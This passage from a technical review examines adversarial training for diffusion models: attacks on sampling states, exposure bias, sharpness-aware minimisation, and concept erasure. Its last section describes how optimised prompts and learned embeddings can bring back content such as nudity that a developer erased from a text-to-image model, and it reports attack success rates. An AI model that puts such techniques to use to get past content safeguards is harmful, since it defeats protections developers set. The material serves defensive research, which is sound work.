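4. Compute the gradient of $\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t+\delta,t)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|_2^2$, move every entry by $r(t)/\sqrt3$ in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clip the result to the radius.
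5. Build $x_t^{\text{adv}}$ from this perturbation and update the weights with the loss above.

Step 4 is a single FGSM step. It needs the random start because at $\delta=0$ the two noise estimates are identical and the gradient is zero. The step length $r(t)/\sqrt3$ equals the standard deviation of the random start.

The radius is

$$r(t)=\frac{\big(\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\big)^{\omega}+\gamma\beta}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

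with $\omega=2$ and $\gamma=8/255$ in the experiments. The mixing formula multiplies $\delta$ by $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$, so each number in the sampling state can change by at most $(1-\bar\alpha_t)+\gamma\beta$. Near the start of generation, where the state is almost pure noise, this limit is about 1, as large as the standard deviation of the noise itself. When the noise has fallen to 0.3, the limit is about 0.12.

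Briglia and colleagues give two reasons for this schedule in the preprint. A large radius while the picture's content is forming could merge two modes and smooth the result too much. A radius that fell to zero at the end would leave noise in the picture, so the small constant $\gamma\beta$ keeps it above zero. The weight $\lambda_t=\lambda\sqrt3/(\beta\,r(t))$ falls as the radius grows, with $\lambda=0.3$.

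The defence makes training about 2.5 times slower. An ordinary training step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network. The defence roughly doubles that and adds a backward pass to find the perturbation. It does not slow generation.

### Attacking the sampling state

The test attack perturbs the state during generation. At each attacked step, it computes the average next state that the sampler would produce, then repeats the calculation after adding a little random noise to the current state. It takes the gradient of the squared distance between the two averages and moves every number in the current state in the direction of the gradient's sign by $\sigma_t$, the standard deviation of the fresh noise that the sampler normally adds at that step. Sampling then continues from the perturbed state.

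PGD uses 20 smaller steps of $\sigma_t/20$ in place of the single FGSM step. The third attack, expectation-over-transformation PGD (EoT-PGD), also averages its gradients over five draws of the sampler's noise. Averaging matters because random sampling can hide a weakness from an attacker, as *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) found for diffusion models that clean up attacked images. The table shows the FID of the generated images.

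| Attack | Model | 250 of 1,000 steps attacked | 500 steps | 750 steps | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Ordinary | 49.8 | 131.7 | 190.4 | 243.4 |
| FGSM | Robust | 19.3 | 52.0 | 90.7 | 127.7 |
| PGD | Ordinary | 55.7 | 134.5 | 200.3 | 248.1 |
| PGD | Robust | 22.7 | 55.8 | 98.1 | 128.6 |
| EoT-PGD | Ordinary | 57.6 | 132.7 | 196.0 | 248.6 |
| EoT-PGD | Robust | 25.9 | 61.2 | 100.2 | 132.6 |

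Briglia and colleagues do not name the dataset for this test, but they also plot the Inception Score, another quality measure, and its scale fits only their CIFAR-10 models.

The robust model had a much lower FID in every comparison. With half the steps attacked by FGSM, its FID was about the same as the ordinary model's with a quarter attacked. Briglia and colleagues judged the robust model's pictures decent with up to half the steps attacked. With three quarters attacked, both models failed.

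PGD did only slightly more damage than FGSM, but this is weak evidence that the robust model would withstand a stronger search. PGD's twenty steps of $\sigma_t/20$ cover a total distance of $\sigma_t$, so they can do little to correct a poor start. All three attacks are also based on only the next sampling step. The effect of a perturbation that moves the next state furthest may shrink in later steps, whereas an attacker who backpropagated through the remaining steps could target the final image. The FGSM attack also closely resembles the search used in training, which should favour the robust model.

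Some of the benefit may come from removing extra noise, whatever the attack's direction. A perturbation as large as the fresh noise roughly doubles the variance added to the state at that step. An ordinary denoiser is trained for a particular noise level at each timestep and may leave the excess in the image, while the robust model has been trained to remove extra noise. Applying the same number of random perturbations of equal size would separate this effect from resistance to a chosen direction, but the paper includes no such test.

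Nor do these results show that individual pictures are stable, because FID does not track them. Briglia and colleagues did not measure gain.

The attacker in this test has the model's weights and can change the sampling state at hundreds of steps. Briglia and colleagues present the attack as a way to study how sensitive generation is, not as a practical threat. They did not test perturbing only the starting noise, which an outsider might be able to choose, and their models take no photograph or prompt that could be attacked.

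### The cost on clean training images

The next table gives FIDs measured without an attack. DDPM, unlike DDIM, adds fresh noise at each sampling step. In the noisy datasets, 90 per cent of the training images had added Gaussian noise. The noise levels are standard deviations on a scale where CIFAR-10's standard deviation is 0.5. The FID always compares the generated pictures with clean ones.

| Dataset | Noise in training images | Ordinary, DDPM | Robust, DDPM | Ordinary, DDIM | Robust, DDIM |
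|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 7.2 | 28.7 | 11.6 | 31.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 58.1 | 24.7 | 59.3 | 25.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 102.7 | 24.8 | 105.4 | 24.9 |
| CelebA | None | 3.5 | 19.8 | 6.2 | 17.6 |
| CelebA | 0.1 | 54.9 | 14.5 | 41.3 | 18.0 |
| CelebA | 0.2 | 96.0 | 16.5 | 89.3 | 20.2 |
| LSUN bedrooms | None | 9.9 | 57.1 | 27.0 | 48.8 |
| LSUN bedrooms | 0.1 | 53.8 | 44.1 | 50.5 | 48.9 |
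| LSUN bedrooms | 0.2 | 95.9 | 44.3 | 82.2 | 62.0 |

With the DDPM sampler, adversarial training on clean data raised FID to about four times its original value on CIFAR-10 and almost six times on CelebA and LSUN, although Briglia and colleagues describe the increase as slight. The loss of quality is especially large for the LSUN bedrooms, which are the largest images of the three datasets at 256 × 256 pixels.

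The robust model's pictures look smoother. Objects remain recognisable, but background clutter and fine detail disappear. Briglia and colleagues suggest that their model scores worse on FID because it removes background noise typical of CIFAR-10. That may be part of the reason, but the missing detail was in the training photographs, which a generator is supposed to reproduce. Some detail returned with longer training on LSUN. A lower $\lambda$ also preserves more detail but weakens noise removal, and a $\lambda$ of 0.5 smoothed the pictures too much.

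The Gaussian example explains why the new penalty smooths. A noise estimate that shifts by $\delta$ leaves the clean-image estimate unchanged, so the penalty reduces how much the clean-image estimate responds to the state. The best $k$ is now the one for data with variance $s^2/(1+w)$. With random perturbations and the published settings, the variance of 0.25 would fall to about 0.22 at $\bar\alpha_t=0.5$ and 0.21 at $\bar\alpha_t=0.01$. Equivariance training thus makes the model treat some real variation as noise and remove it. This error is in the opposite direction from that of invariance training and is much smaller.

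Adversarial training had the opposite effect on variation when it was applied earlier to normalising flows. These invertible networks convert images to Gaussian noise and back, so the probability of an image under the model can be calculated exactly. Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*, used PGD to make ordinary photographs appear improbable. For the flow GLOW, changing each colour value in CIFAR-10 pictures by at most 4 levels out of 255 raised the average negative log-likelihood from 3.4 to 320 bits per dimension, where lower is better. Training on perturbed pictures alone reduced the score under the same attack to 5.3, but worsened the score on clean pictures to 4.7. Training on equal numbers of clean and perturbed pictures gave 5.3 under attack and 3.6 on clean pictures. These scores measure likelihood, not the quality of generated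 images. For Gaussian data, Pope and colleagues prove that each round of adversarial training widens the model's distribution, because the flow learns the perturbed pictures as if they were real. The denoiser of Briglia and colleagues instead learns to remove the perturbation, which narrows the distribution.

The robust diffusion model also copied its training data less. Briglia and colleagues generated 50,000 images with each CIFAR-10 model and used DINOv2, a pretrained image network, to compare them with the training images. Fewer of the robust model's images had a similarity above 0.9, which roughly indicates a copy. Some of this reduction may come from the loss of detail, since a smoothed copy resembles the original less.

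### When the training images are noisy

The ranking reverses when the training images are noisy, and the robust model has a lower FID than the ordinary one under both samplers in every noisy row of the table. An ordinary model learns the noise and reproduces it, whereas the robust model smooths much of it away. On ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, robust training lowered FID from 97.6 to 83.8 at a noise level of 0.1 and from 129.4 to 80.3 at 0.2. The pictures were still poor, but Briglia and colleagues describe these results as early.

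Using adversarial rather than random perturbations in training lowers FID substantially. On noisy CIFAR-10, adversarial perturbations gave an FID of 24.7 at a noise level of 0.1 and 24.8 at 0.2, compared with 79.2 and 68.0 for random ones. Briglia and colleagues write that even random perturbations bring FID far below the baselines, which holds at 0.2 but not at 0.1, where the ordinary model's FID of 58.1 is better than 79.2.

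A likely reason is that the search concentrates on fine variation. It looks for perturbations that change the noise estimate most. For Gaussian data, a perturbation $\delta$ along a direction with variance $s^2$ shifts the ideal noise estimate by

$$\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t s^2+1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\delta$$

The shift is almost the full $\delta$ in directions where the images hardly vary, and much smaller where they vary a lot. The search therefore favours directions with little variation, and the penalty suppresses variation most strongly there. In photographs, these directions mostly correspond to fine texture, where added noise also stands out. The model would then lose noise and texture together while keeping the large shapes, as the pictures show.

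The method needs no information about which images are noisy. Briglia and colleagues compared it with an earlier technique by Daras and colleagues that normally uses the noise level and labels marking each image as clean or noisy. When they supplied the correct noise level but labelled images correctly only 10 per cent of the time, the earlier technique's FID on CIFAR-10 was 94.5 at a noise level of 0.1. With no distinction between clean and noisy images, its FID was 102.7. The comparison is fair for data of unknown quality, but it does not show how the robust model would perform against the earlier technique with accurate labels.

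Developers may be able to avoid much of the computation that adversarial training requires by adding it late. On noisy CelebA images, Briglia and colleagues trained a model normally and used the adversarial loss only for the last 100 passes through the data. This gave FIDs of 23.3 and 25.8 at the two noise levels, compared with 14.5 and 16.5 for adversarial training from the start and 65.4 and 100.7 for training without it. They did not report how late adversarial training affects a model of clean images, or whether it protects against attacks.

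### Why a mild attack improves the robust model's FID

On clean CIFAR-10, the robust model's FID was 28.7 without an attack and 19.3 when FGSM perturbed a quarter of the sampling steps. PGD and EoT-PGD at the same setting also lowered the FID, to 22.7 and 25.9. An attack should not improve a generator, and Briglia and colleagues do not explain the result.

The smoothing may explain this. If the robust model removes too much fine variation, a mild disturbance during sampling can restore some of it. The added texture can improve FID even if it is wrong in individual images, because FID compares the statistics of the whole set with those of real photographs. A stronger attack adds too much disturbance, and FID rises again.

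Two other results fit this account. With the DDPM sampler, adding noise to the training images improved the robust model's FID on all three datasets, even though FID was measured against clean images. On CelebA, it fell from 19.8 to 14.5. With DDIM, it improved only on CIFAR-10.

The second result comes from shorter sampling runs. When Briglia and colleagues halved the number of steps from 1,000 to 500, the robust model's FID on clean CIFAR-10 improved from 28.7 to 24.3. Its pictures had brighter colours and more detail, perhaps because fewer steps mean less repeated smoothing. The ordinary model's FID worsened from 7.2 to 28.1, and with 300 steps it reached 224.4, against 37.9 for the robust model. Briglia and colleagues present this as an advantage for fast sampling, but without an attack, the ordinary model with all 1,000 steps still had a far better FID than the robust model at any setting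 they tried.

There are also simpler possible explanations. The attack table contains no run without an attack, so the 28.7 comes from a separate experiment, which may have used a different version of the model. The paper also does not specify which 250 steps were attacked. The timing matters because the model has many steps left to correct a perturbation made early in sampling, but few to correct a late one.

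Whatever its cause, the drop in FID to 19.3 is not evidence that the attack left the images unchanged. It also makes the defence look better than it is in the 250-step comparison, because the attack may have partly corrected a fault that the defence introduced. Running the robust model with the same settings and no attack, then with random perturbations of equal size, would show whether added noise is enough to lower its FID.

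## Adversarial training that improves image quality

In experiments by Briglia and colleagues, adversarial training protected a diffusion model against attacks but made its ordinary pictures much worse. Wang and colleagues trained on far smaller perturbations, and their pictures improved in almost every test. Their aim was also different, because they wanted the denoiser to tolerate the errors it makes during sampling.

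### How sampling errors build up

Exposure bias is the mismatch between a denoiser's training images and the states it produces during sampling. The term comes from language models, which are trained to continue human text but later have to continue their own. *Frequency Regulation for Exposure Bias Mitigation in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which prediction errors and the solver's finite steps push the sampling state off its ideal path, the next noise estimate is then less accurate, and the state drifts further. Flow models have the same problem, which *ReflexFlow* (2025) defines as the change in predicted velocity when the sampled state replaces the ideal one.

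Wang and colleagues measure the drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Let $q(x_t)$ be the true distribution of noisy images and $p_\theta(x_t)$ the distribution that the sampler produces. Then

$$D_{KL}\big(q(x_t)\,\|\,p_\theta(x_t)\big)\le D_{KL}\big(q(x_{t+1})\,\|\,p_\theta(x_{t+1})\big)+L_t$$

where $L_t$ is the error of one denoising step, measured on true noisy images. The errors add up from step to step. They do not multiply as in the product bound, because this bound compares whole distributions and does not track individual pictures.

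Large steps make each $L_t$ worse. The model draws the next state from a Gaussian, but Wang and colleagues show that a Gaussian can match the true distribution only if the noisy data are Gaussian or the step is very small. *Few-Step Diffusion Sampling Through Instance-Aware Discretizations* (2026) also reports that exposure bias is most harmful when the sampler takes few steps.

The obvious remedy is to train the denoiser on states it has generated itself. *MixFlow Training* (2025) notes that this takes too much computation for standard models with many steps. *SOAR* (2026) does it in a later training stage, where the model learns to correct states from its own sampling runs. Input perturbation takes less computation. It adds Gaussian noise to the training states to imitate sampling errors, but according to *MixFlow Training*, it can make results worse if the noise is too strong or too weak.

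### Training for the worst nearby distribution

Wang and colleagues avoid generating the sampler's states by assuming that their distribution lies close to the true one. They then train for the worst distribution in that neighbourhood, an approach called distributionally robust optimisation:

$$\min_\theta\sum_t\ \sup_{\tilde q:\ D_{KL}(q(x_{t+1})\|\tilde q(x_{t+1}))\le\eta_0} D_{KL}\big(\tilde q(x_t|x_{t+1})\,\|\,p_\theta(x_t|x_{t+1})\big)$$

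Every candidate $\tilde q$ must satisfy $\tilde q(x_t)=q(x_t)$, so a step that starts from the wrong distribution must still end at the right one. Suppose the worst-case error is at most $\eta_0$ at every step, and the starting noise is also within $\eta_0$ of its true distribution. Wang and colleagues prove that the distribution of generated images then stays within $\eta_0$ of the distribution of real images, however many steps the sampler takes. They take the sampler's own distribution as $\tilde q$, which removes the inherited error from the bound. The condition is demanding, though, and training includes no test of whether the network meets it.

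A search over distributions is impractical, so the method perturbs individual states:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{\|\delta\|\le\eta}\Big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t+\delta,t)-\epsilon-\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\Big\|^2\right]$$

The last term is the equivariant shift that Briglia and colleagues also require. Input perturbation leaves the target at $\epsilon$.

The guarantee for distributions does not apply to this loss. Wang and colleagues prove that some choice of perturbations makes the two problems equivalent, but do not identify it. The practical loss uses the most harmful perturbation within a fixed radius, which the training algorithm finds only approximately.

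### An adversarial search at little extra cost

PGD runs several backward passes to find a perturbation before it updates the weights once. Wang and colleagues use "free" adversarial training, which gets both updates from the same backward pass:

1. Draw an image, a timestep and noise, mix them into $x_t$, and set $\delta=0$.
2. Compute the loss at $x_t+\delta$ and its gradients with respect to the weights and $\delta$.
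3. Update the weights, and move $\delta$ a distance $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the weights have had $K$ updates, then draw new data.

For diffusion models, $K$ was 3 or 5. With the same number of weight updates, this method trained 2.6 times faster than three-step PGD and had a better FID with three of four samplers.

The first update in each round uses no perturbation, and by the last update $\delta$ has a length of at most $(K-1)\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.1$, the best setting for CIFAR-10, that is at most 0.4. A perturbation of length 0.4 changes the 3,072 values in each image by a root-mean-square of 0.007, compared with the images' standard deviation of 0.5.

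### FID with few and many sampling steps

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained diffusion models for CIFAR-10 and 64 × 64 ImageNet with the ordinary loss, with input perturbation or with adversarial training, using the same amount of compute for each. The table gives the FID after ordinary fine-tuning, then after adversarial fine-tuning. IDDPM adds fresh noise at each step, DPM-Solver is a more accurate deterministic sampler than DDIM, and ES scales down the predicted noise to counteract exposure bias.

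| Dataset | Sampler | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | IDDPM | 36.91 → 37.15 | 21.94 → 15.88 | 10.58 → 6.60 | 4.34 → 3.34 |
| CIFAR-10 | DDIM | 29.30 → 26.38 | 12.06 → 9.30 | 6.80 → 4.40 | 4.15 → 3.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | ES | 63.46 → 41.07 | 17.03 → 14.68 | 5.19 → 4.36 | 2.52 → 2.48 |
| CIFAR-10 | DPM-Solver | 22.98 → 18.40 | 5.29 → 4.81 | 3.41 → 3.28 | 3.12 → 3.01 |
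| ImageNet | IDDPM | 78.87 → 45.65 | 27.82 → 19.18 | 12.80 → 8.28 | 5.26 → 4.01 |
| ImageNet | DDIM | 60.32 → 43.04 | 15.04 → 12.15 | 8.32 → 6.20 | 5.48 → 4.67 |
| ImageNet | ES | 72.30 → 43.95 | 21.58 → 14.12 | 8.25 → 6.16 | 3.64 → 3.45 |
| ImageNet | DPM-Solver | 27.82 → 17.36 | 7.22 → 5.78 | 4.64 → 4.56 | 4.15 → 4.34 |

Adversarial training gave better results in 38 of 40 comparisons, including those with eight steps. The gain was largest on ImageNet with five steps, where IDDPM's FID fell by 42 per cent to 45.65, although images with that score are still poor. DPM-Solver's improvement with eight steps, from 9.97 to 6.55, is more useful.

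With more steps, the choice of sampler can matter more than adversarial training. At 50 steps on CIFAR-10, the ordinary model scored 2.52 with ES, while the adversarially trained one scored 3.34 with IDDPM. Combining adversarial training with ES barely helped in this setting, perhaps because both correct the same fault.

Input perturbation did slightly better than adversarial training on ImageNet using IDDPM with 50 steps (FID 3.83 against 4.01). It did badly with DPM-Solver. On CIFAR-10, its FID rose from 6.80 at 10 steps to 10.91 at 50, compared with 3.12 for ordinary fine-tuning at 50 steps. A likely cause is the unshifted target, which teaches the network to ignore the extra noise and so to underestimate noise in general, by about 1 per cent at the usual strength of 0.1. An accurate sampler makes few errors that would offset this bias.

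The method is sensitive to $\alpha$. On CIFAR-10 with IDDPM and 10 steps, FID was 25.48 for $\alpha=0.05$, 15.88 for 0.1 and 27.57 for 0.5, so two of the three settings did worse than ordinary fine-tuning, which scored 21.94. Wang and colleagues chose $\alpha$ and $K$ for their own method but ran input perturbation with its published settings, which favours their method. The result for 0.05 is also surprising, because as $\alpha$ shrinks the method turns into ordinary training on repeated batches, and its FID should approach the ordinary one. Either repeating batches does harm or results vary a lot between runs, and Wang and colleagues do not report repeated runs.

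### Consistency models

A consistency model learns to turn a noisy state at any timestep directly into a clean picture, so it can generate in one step. During training, a pretrained denoiser moves a state $x_{t+1}$ one step along its path to an estimate $\hat x_t$. The consistency model $f$ then learns to return the same picture from both. The estimate $\hat x_t$ is slightly wrong, so training and sampling differ here too. Wang and colleagues add the most harmful small perturbation to it:

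$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{\|\delta\|\le\eta} d\big(f_\theta(\hat x_t+\delta,t),\,f_\theta(x_{t+1},t+1)\big)\Big]$$

where $d$ is a distance between pictures. This loss asks for invariance, which made training fail when Briglia and colleagues applied it to noise estimates. It suits a consistency model because the output is the clean picture, which should stay the same when only the noise changes.

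They tested this on a latent consistency model based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates 512 × 512 pixel images from text. Both versions trained for 100,000 iterations with the same settings. The table shows FID for 30,000 prompts from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs.

| Training | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.43 | 12.61 | 11.61 | 12.62 |
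| Adversarial | 23.34 | 11.28 | 10.31 | 10.68 |

The pictures also matched their prompts slightly better at every number of steps, according to a score based on CLIP. The percentage improvement in FID was largest at eight steps, at 15 per cent, whereas the diffusion models improved most with few steps. Going from four steps to eight raised the ordinary model's FID by 1.01 and the adversarially trained model's by only 0.37. This would make sense if adversarial training limits the build-up of errors over repeated steps. The experiment did not test random perturbations, so it does not show whether the adversarial search was necessary.

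### Robustness to the model's own errors

Wang and colleagues use "robustness" to mean tolerance of the model's own errors. The title of their paper includes the phrase "better adversarial robustness", but they tested no deliberate attacks and calculated every FID from ordinary sampling.

Wang and colleagues' training perturbations are also much smaller than the attacks of Briglia and colleagues, who changed every number in the state by the standard deviation of the sampler's fresh noise. If that standard deviation is 0.1, the attack on a CIFAR-10 state has an $\ell_2$ length of 5.5, about 14 times the largest perturbation used in training. It would be surprising if their training protected a model against an attack that large.

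Even the model's tolerance of sampling errors is inferred from FID, since Wang and colleagues did not measure how far the sampled states lie from true noisy images. Adversarial training might instead improve FID by smoothing the denoiser, so that its output changes less along the sampling path. Large steps would then be more accurate, and the model would have fewer errors to tolerate.

### Why quality rose here and fell elsewhere

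Several differences could explain why adversarial training improved Wang and colleagues' images but worsened those of Briglia and colleagues. The table compares their CIFAR-10 experiments. Perturbation sizes are $\ell_2$ limits, with Briglia and colleagues' random factor $\beta$ set to 1.

| Difference | Wang and colleagues | Briglia and colleagues | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation size | At most 0.4 | From 1.7 at low noise to 57 at high noise | Partly tested: raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.5 worsened FID at every number of steps |
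| Norm | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_\infty$ | Tested: $\ell_\infty$ did worse than $\ell_2$ but still beat ordinary fine-tuning with three of four samplers |
| Loss target | The actual noise plus the shift | The network's own estimate plus the shift | Inference |
| Starting point | Pretrained model | Untrained model | Tested: adversarial training from scratch also improved FID |
| Sampling steps | 5 to 200 | 300 to 1,000 | Partly tested: Briglia and colleagues' robust model won at 300 and 500 steps |

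The size of the perturbations is probably the main reason. In the Gaussian example from the previous section, random perturbations of length 0.4 at a noise level of 0.3 would make the model underestimate the variance of the images by only 0.06 per cent. With the settings of Briglia and colleagues, it would underestimate the variance by about 7 per cent. But neither team tested perturbations of intermediate size, and even $\alpha=0.5$ gave a better FID than ordinary fine-tuning at 20 and 50 steps.

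Wang and colleagues' method does not require fine-tuning. When they trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, it learned more slowly for the first 100,000 iterations but had a clear advantage by 200,000 when sampling with 50 DDIM steps.

The number of sampling steps accounts for part of the disagreement. Briglia and colleagues' robust model did much worse than the ordinary model at 1,000 steps, where the ordinary model makes few errors that need correcting, but did better on shorter runs. Wang and colleagues' advantage also shrank on longer runs with most samplers. With 200 steps on ImageNet, FID fell only from 3.48 to 3.16 with IDDPM, and it rose from 2.98 to 3.10 with ES.

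The loss target may also contribute, since Briglia and colleagues chose theirs partly to make the network smoother. No experiment compares the two targets on clean images with equal perturbations.

### Perturbing the weights instead

Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Flatness in Generative Models*, perturb the network's weights and leave its inputs alone. They look for a flat minimum, a set of weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. Their method, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), solves

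$$\min_w\ \max_{\|e\|\le\rho}\ \mathrm{loss}(w+e)$$

At each update, SAM moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. This takes about twice the computation of an ordinary update. Lee, Seo and colleagues compared methods at equal numbers of updates, so SAM used more computation.

One argument that flatness protects against exposure bias is that, for a simplified score model, changing the weights has the same effect on the loss as changing the data distribution. The proof assumes that the score is linear in the trained weights and that all activations are positive. The main theorem also gives only an upper limit on how large a change in distribution a flat model tolerates, while a guarantee of robustness would need a lower limit.

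The table shows FID for unconditional models with DDPM sampling. All three versions use an exponential moving average (EMA) of the weights, as is common.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 20 steps | CIFAR-10, 100 steps | LSUN Tower, 20 steps | LSUN Tower, 100 steps | FFHQ, 20 steps | FFHQ, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.63 | 4.06 | 7.87 | 2.49 | 19.03 | 6.19 |
| Input perturbation | 9.10 | 3.46 | 7.66 | 2.43 | 11.72 | 4.00 |
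| SAM | 7.00 | 3.18 | 6.66 | 2.30 | 11.41 | 5.04 |

SAM improved on ordinary training in every setting tested and did worse than input perturbation only on FFHQ with 100 steps. Its effect on CIFAR-10 with 20 steps is similar to that of Wang and colleagues' adversarial training, which lowered FID from 10.58 to 6.60 with a comparable sampler.

Image quality can also improve without a flatter minimum. Lee, Seo and colleagues measured flatness by adding random noise to the weights and measuring the loss, and found that input perturbation and weight averaging both lowered FID without making the minimum flatter. A more refined form of averaging, which combines saved weights after training, reached an FID of 6.58 on CIFAR-10 at 20 steps without SAM and 6.50 with it.

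The evidence is stronger for quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Rounding the weights from 32 bits to 8 raised the FID of the ordinary averaged model from 10.63 to 20.65, while SAM's rose only from 7.00 to 7.20. At 4 bits and without averaging, SAM's FID was 41.45, while ordinary training and input perturbation both scored above 200. Rounding changes the weights slightly, and SAM trains a network to tolerate small weight changes.

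The evidence on perturbed inputs is indirect. Lee, Seo and colleagues compared the length of the predicted noise vector during sampling with its length on true noisy images, and found that the two were closer with SAM. But two noise estimates can have the same length and point in different directions. UNIST, the team's university, nevertheless credits SAM in a press release with "a sevenfold increase in resistance to adversarial attacks". The preprint, conference slides and supplement contain no attack experiment that could support this figure.

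## Adversarial training against altered prompts

Anyone who uses a text-to-image generator can change the prompt, unlike the sampling state. Some altered prompts bring back content that the developer trained the model not to produce, such as nudity or an artist's style. Developers have responded by training on harmful prompts to keep that content out.

### From words to a condition

The generator splits a prompt into tokens (words or parts of words) and looks up a vector, called a token embedding, for each. The text encoder, a transformer, then combines these embeddings so that each output vector also depends on other words in the prompt. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions. The encoder's output is the condition in the conditional Grönwall bound, so a changed prompt affects every sampling step.

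Concept erasure fine-tunes a finished model so that it stops drawing a chosen concept. A common method, ESD (erased Stable Diffusion), trains the denoiser to answer the concept's prompt $c_e$ with the noise estimate

$$\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t|\varnothing)-\eta\big[\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t|c_e)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t|\varnothing)\big]$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights, $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt and $\eta$ sets the strength. The bracket is the direction in which the prompt normally steers the picture, so the edited model steers the opposite way.

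This changes the response to one prompt, but other prompts can still lead to the same content. *AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the noise estimates for five related words. In the original model, "nudity" and "naked" gave similar estimates, while those for "sexual", "erotic" and "impure" were quite different. Erasing "nudity" with ESD shifted the estimates for the first two words but had little effect on the other three. The edited model still produced nudity for 20 per cent of the unaltered test prompts, and for 76 per cent after an attacker optimised them.

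Unlike a small change to a photograph, a small change to a prompt is usually defined by how many tokens an attacker may add or replace, and a single new token can move the embedding a long way. Attackers with access to the model's internals can also adjust the embeddings directly, without finding words that produce them. According to *VisualErase* (2026), some attacks now recover erased concepts without any text.

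### Two linked problems

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, made the first systematic attempt to combine concept erasure with adversarial training. Their method, AdvUnlearn, alternates between two problems. The inner one searches for a condition $c^*$ that makes the edited model behave as the original did when asked for the concept:

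$$c^*=\arg\min_{c'\ \text{near}\ c_e}\ \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t|c')-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t|c_e)\|_2^2$$

The outer problem updates the weights $\theta$ to suppress whatever the search found, while leaving the response to ordinary prompts $\tilde c$ unchanged:

$$\min_\theta\ \ell_{\text{ESD}}(\theta,c^*)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde c}\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t|\tilde c)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t|\tilde c)\|_2^2$$

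Here $\ell_{\text{ESD}}$ is the squared distance from the ESD target. In Mądry and colleagues' formulation for classifiers, the attacker maximises the same loss that the defender minimises. In this setting they have separate losses, because the attacker wants to bring back one particular kind of picture, while the defender also has to preserve the model's ability to generate all the others.

The ordinary prompts are 243 phrases of the form "a photo of [object]". Zhang and colleagues used a language model to remove any related to the erased concept, since training on those could have undone the erasure.

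### Why AdvUnlearn hardens the text encoder

The table shows Zhang and colleagues' results for erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The attack success rate is the share of test prompts for which an attack called UnlearnDiffAtk makes the model generate nudity again. FID compares images generated from 10,000 ordinary captions with real photographs.

| Method | Part trained | Attack success | FID |
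|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | Denoiser | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD with adversarial search | Denoiser | 43.48% | 26.48 |
| AdvUnlearn | Denoiser | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |

Adding the search to ESD made the denoiser more robust but visibly damaged ordinary pictures. The penalty on ordinary prompts repaired most of the damage but removed most of the added robustness. The combination achieved both a low attack success rate and an acceptable FID only when applied to the text encoder.

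Zhang and colleagues also chose the text encoder because it has fewer parameters than the denoiser, so it trains faster, and because a developer can move it to another model that uses the same encoder. The transferred encoder cut the attack success rate from 96 to 16 per cent in Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is closely related to the original model, but only from 90 to 61 per cent in DreamShaper, which is more distantly related.

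The defence also made the model follow ordinary prompts less closely. The CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, fell from 31.1 to 29.0 (multiplied by 100, as in the rest of this section), while ESD scored 30.2. Narrower concepts were easier to remove. For Van Gogh's style, attacks succeeded 2 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for ESD, and FID rose only from 16.70 to 16.96. For churches, attacks succeeded 6 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for ESD, and the defence's FID was 18.06.

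The search takes up most of the training time. With 30 search steps, each training iteration took 79 seconds. Using a single step cut that to 12 seconds but raised the attack success rate for nudity to 29 per cent.

### Searching with fewer samples

*Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) traced this serious drawback to the way the search estimates its loss. That loss is an average over many noise draws and timesteps, but AdvUnlearn uses one new draw per search step to save time. Yin and colleagues compared searches that used 100, 10 and 1 draws in total. With fewer draws, the resulting pictures resembled the concept less, so training would suppress the wrong thing.

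Their method, S-GRACE, needs only one draw because it adds a term to the search loss that keeps the embedding close in meaning to the concept, as measured by the original text encoder. It then trains only the text encoder, without backpropagating through the denoiser. Erasing a concept took 4 minutes, compared with 1,170 for AdvUnlearn.

The next table gives their results for nudity. P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk optimise additions to a prompt, Ring-A-Bell builds prompts without using the model under attack, and CCE learns a new token embedding from example pictures. STEREO is a defence that alternates between searching for such embeddings and erasing the concept further. The FIDs come from 30,000 captions and are not comparable with those in the previous table.

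| Defence | Unaltered prompts | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | CCE | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | – | 14.05 | 31.3 |
| ESD | 14.0% | 75.0% | 26.1% | 80.0% | – | 14.36 | 30.1 |
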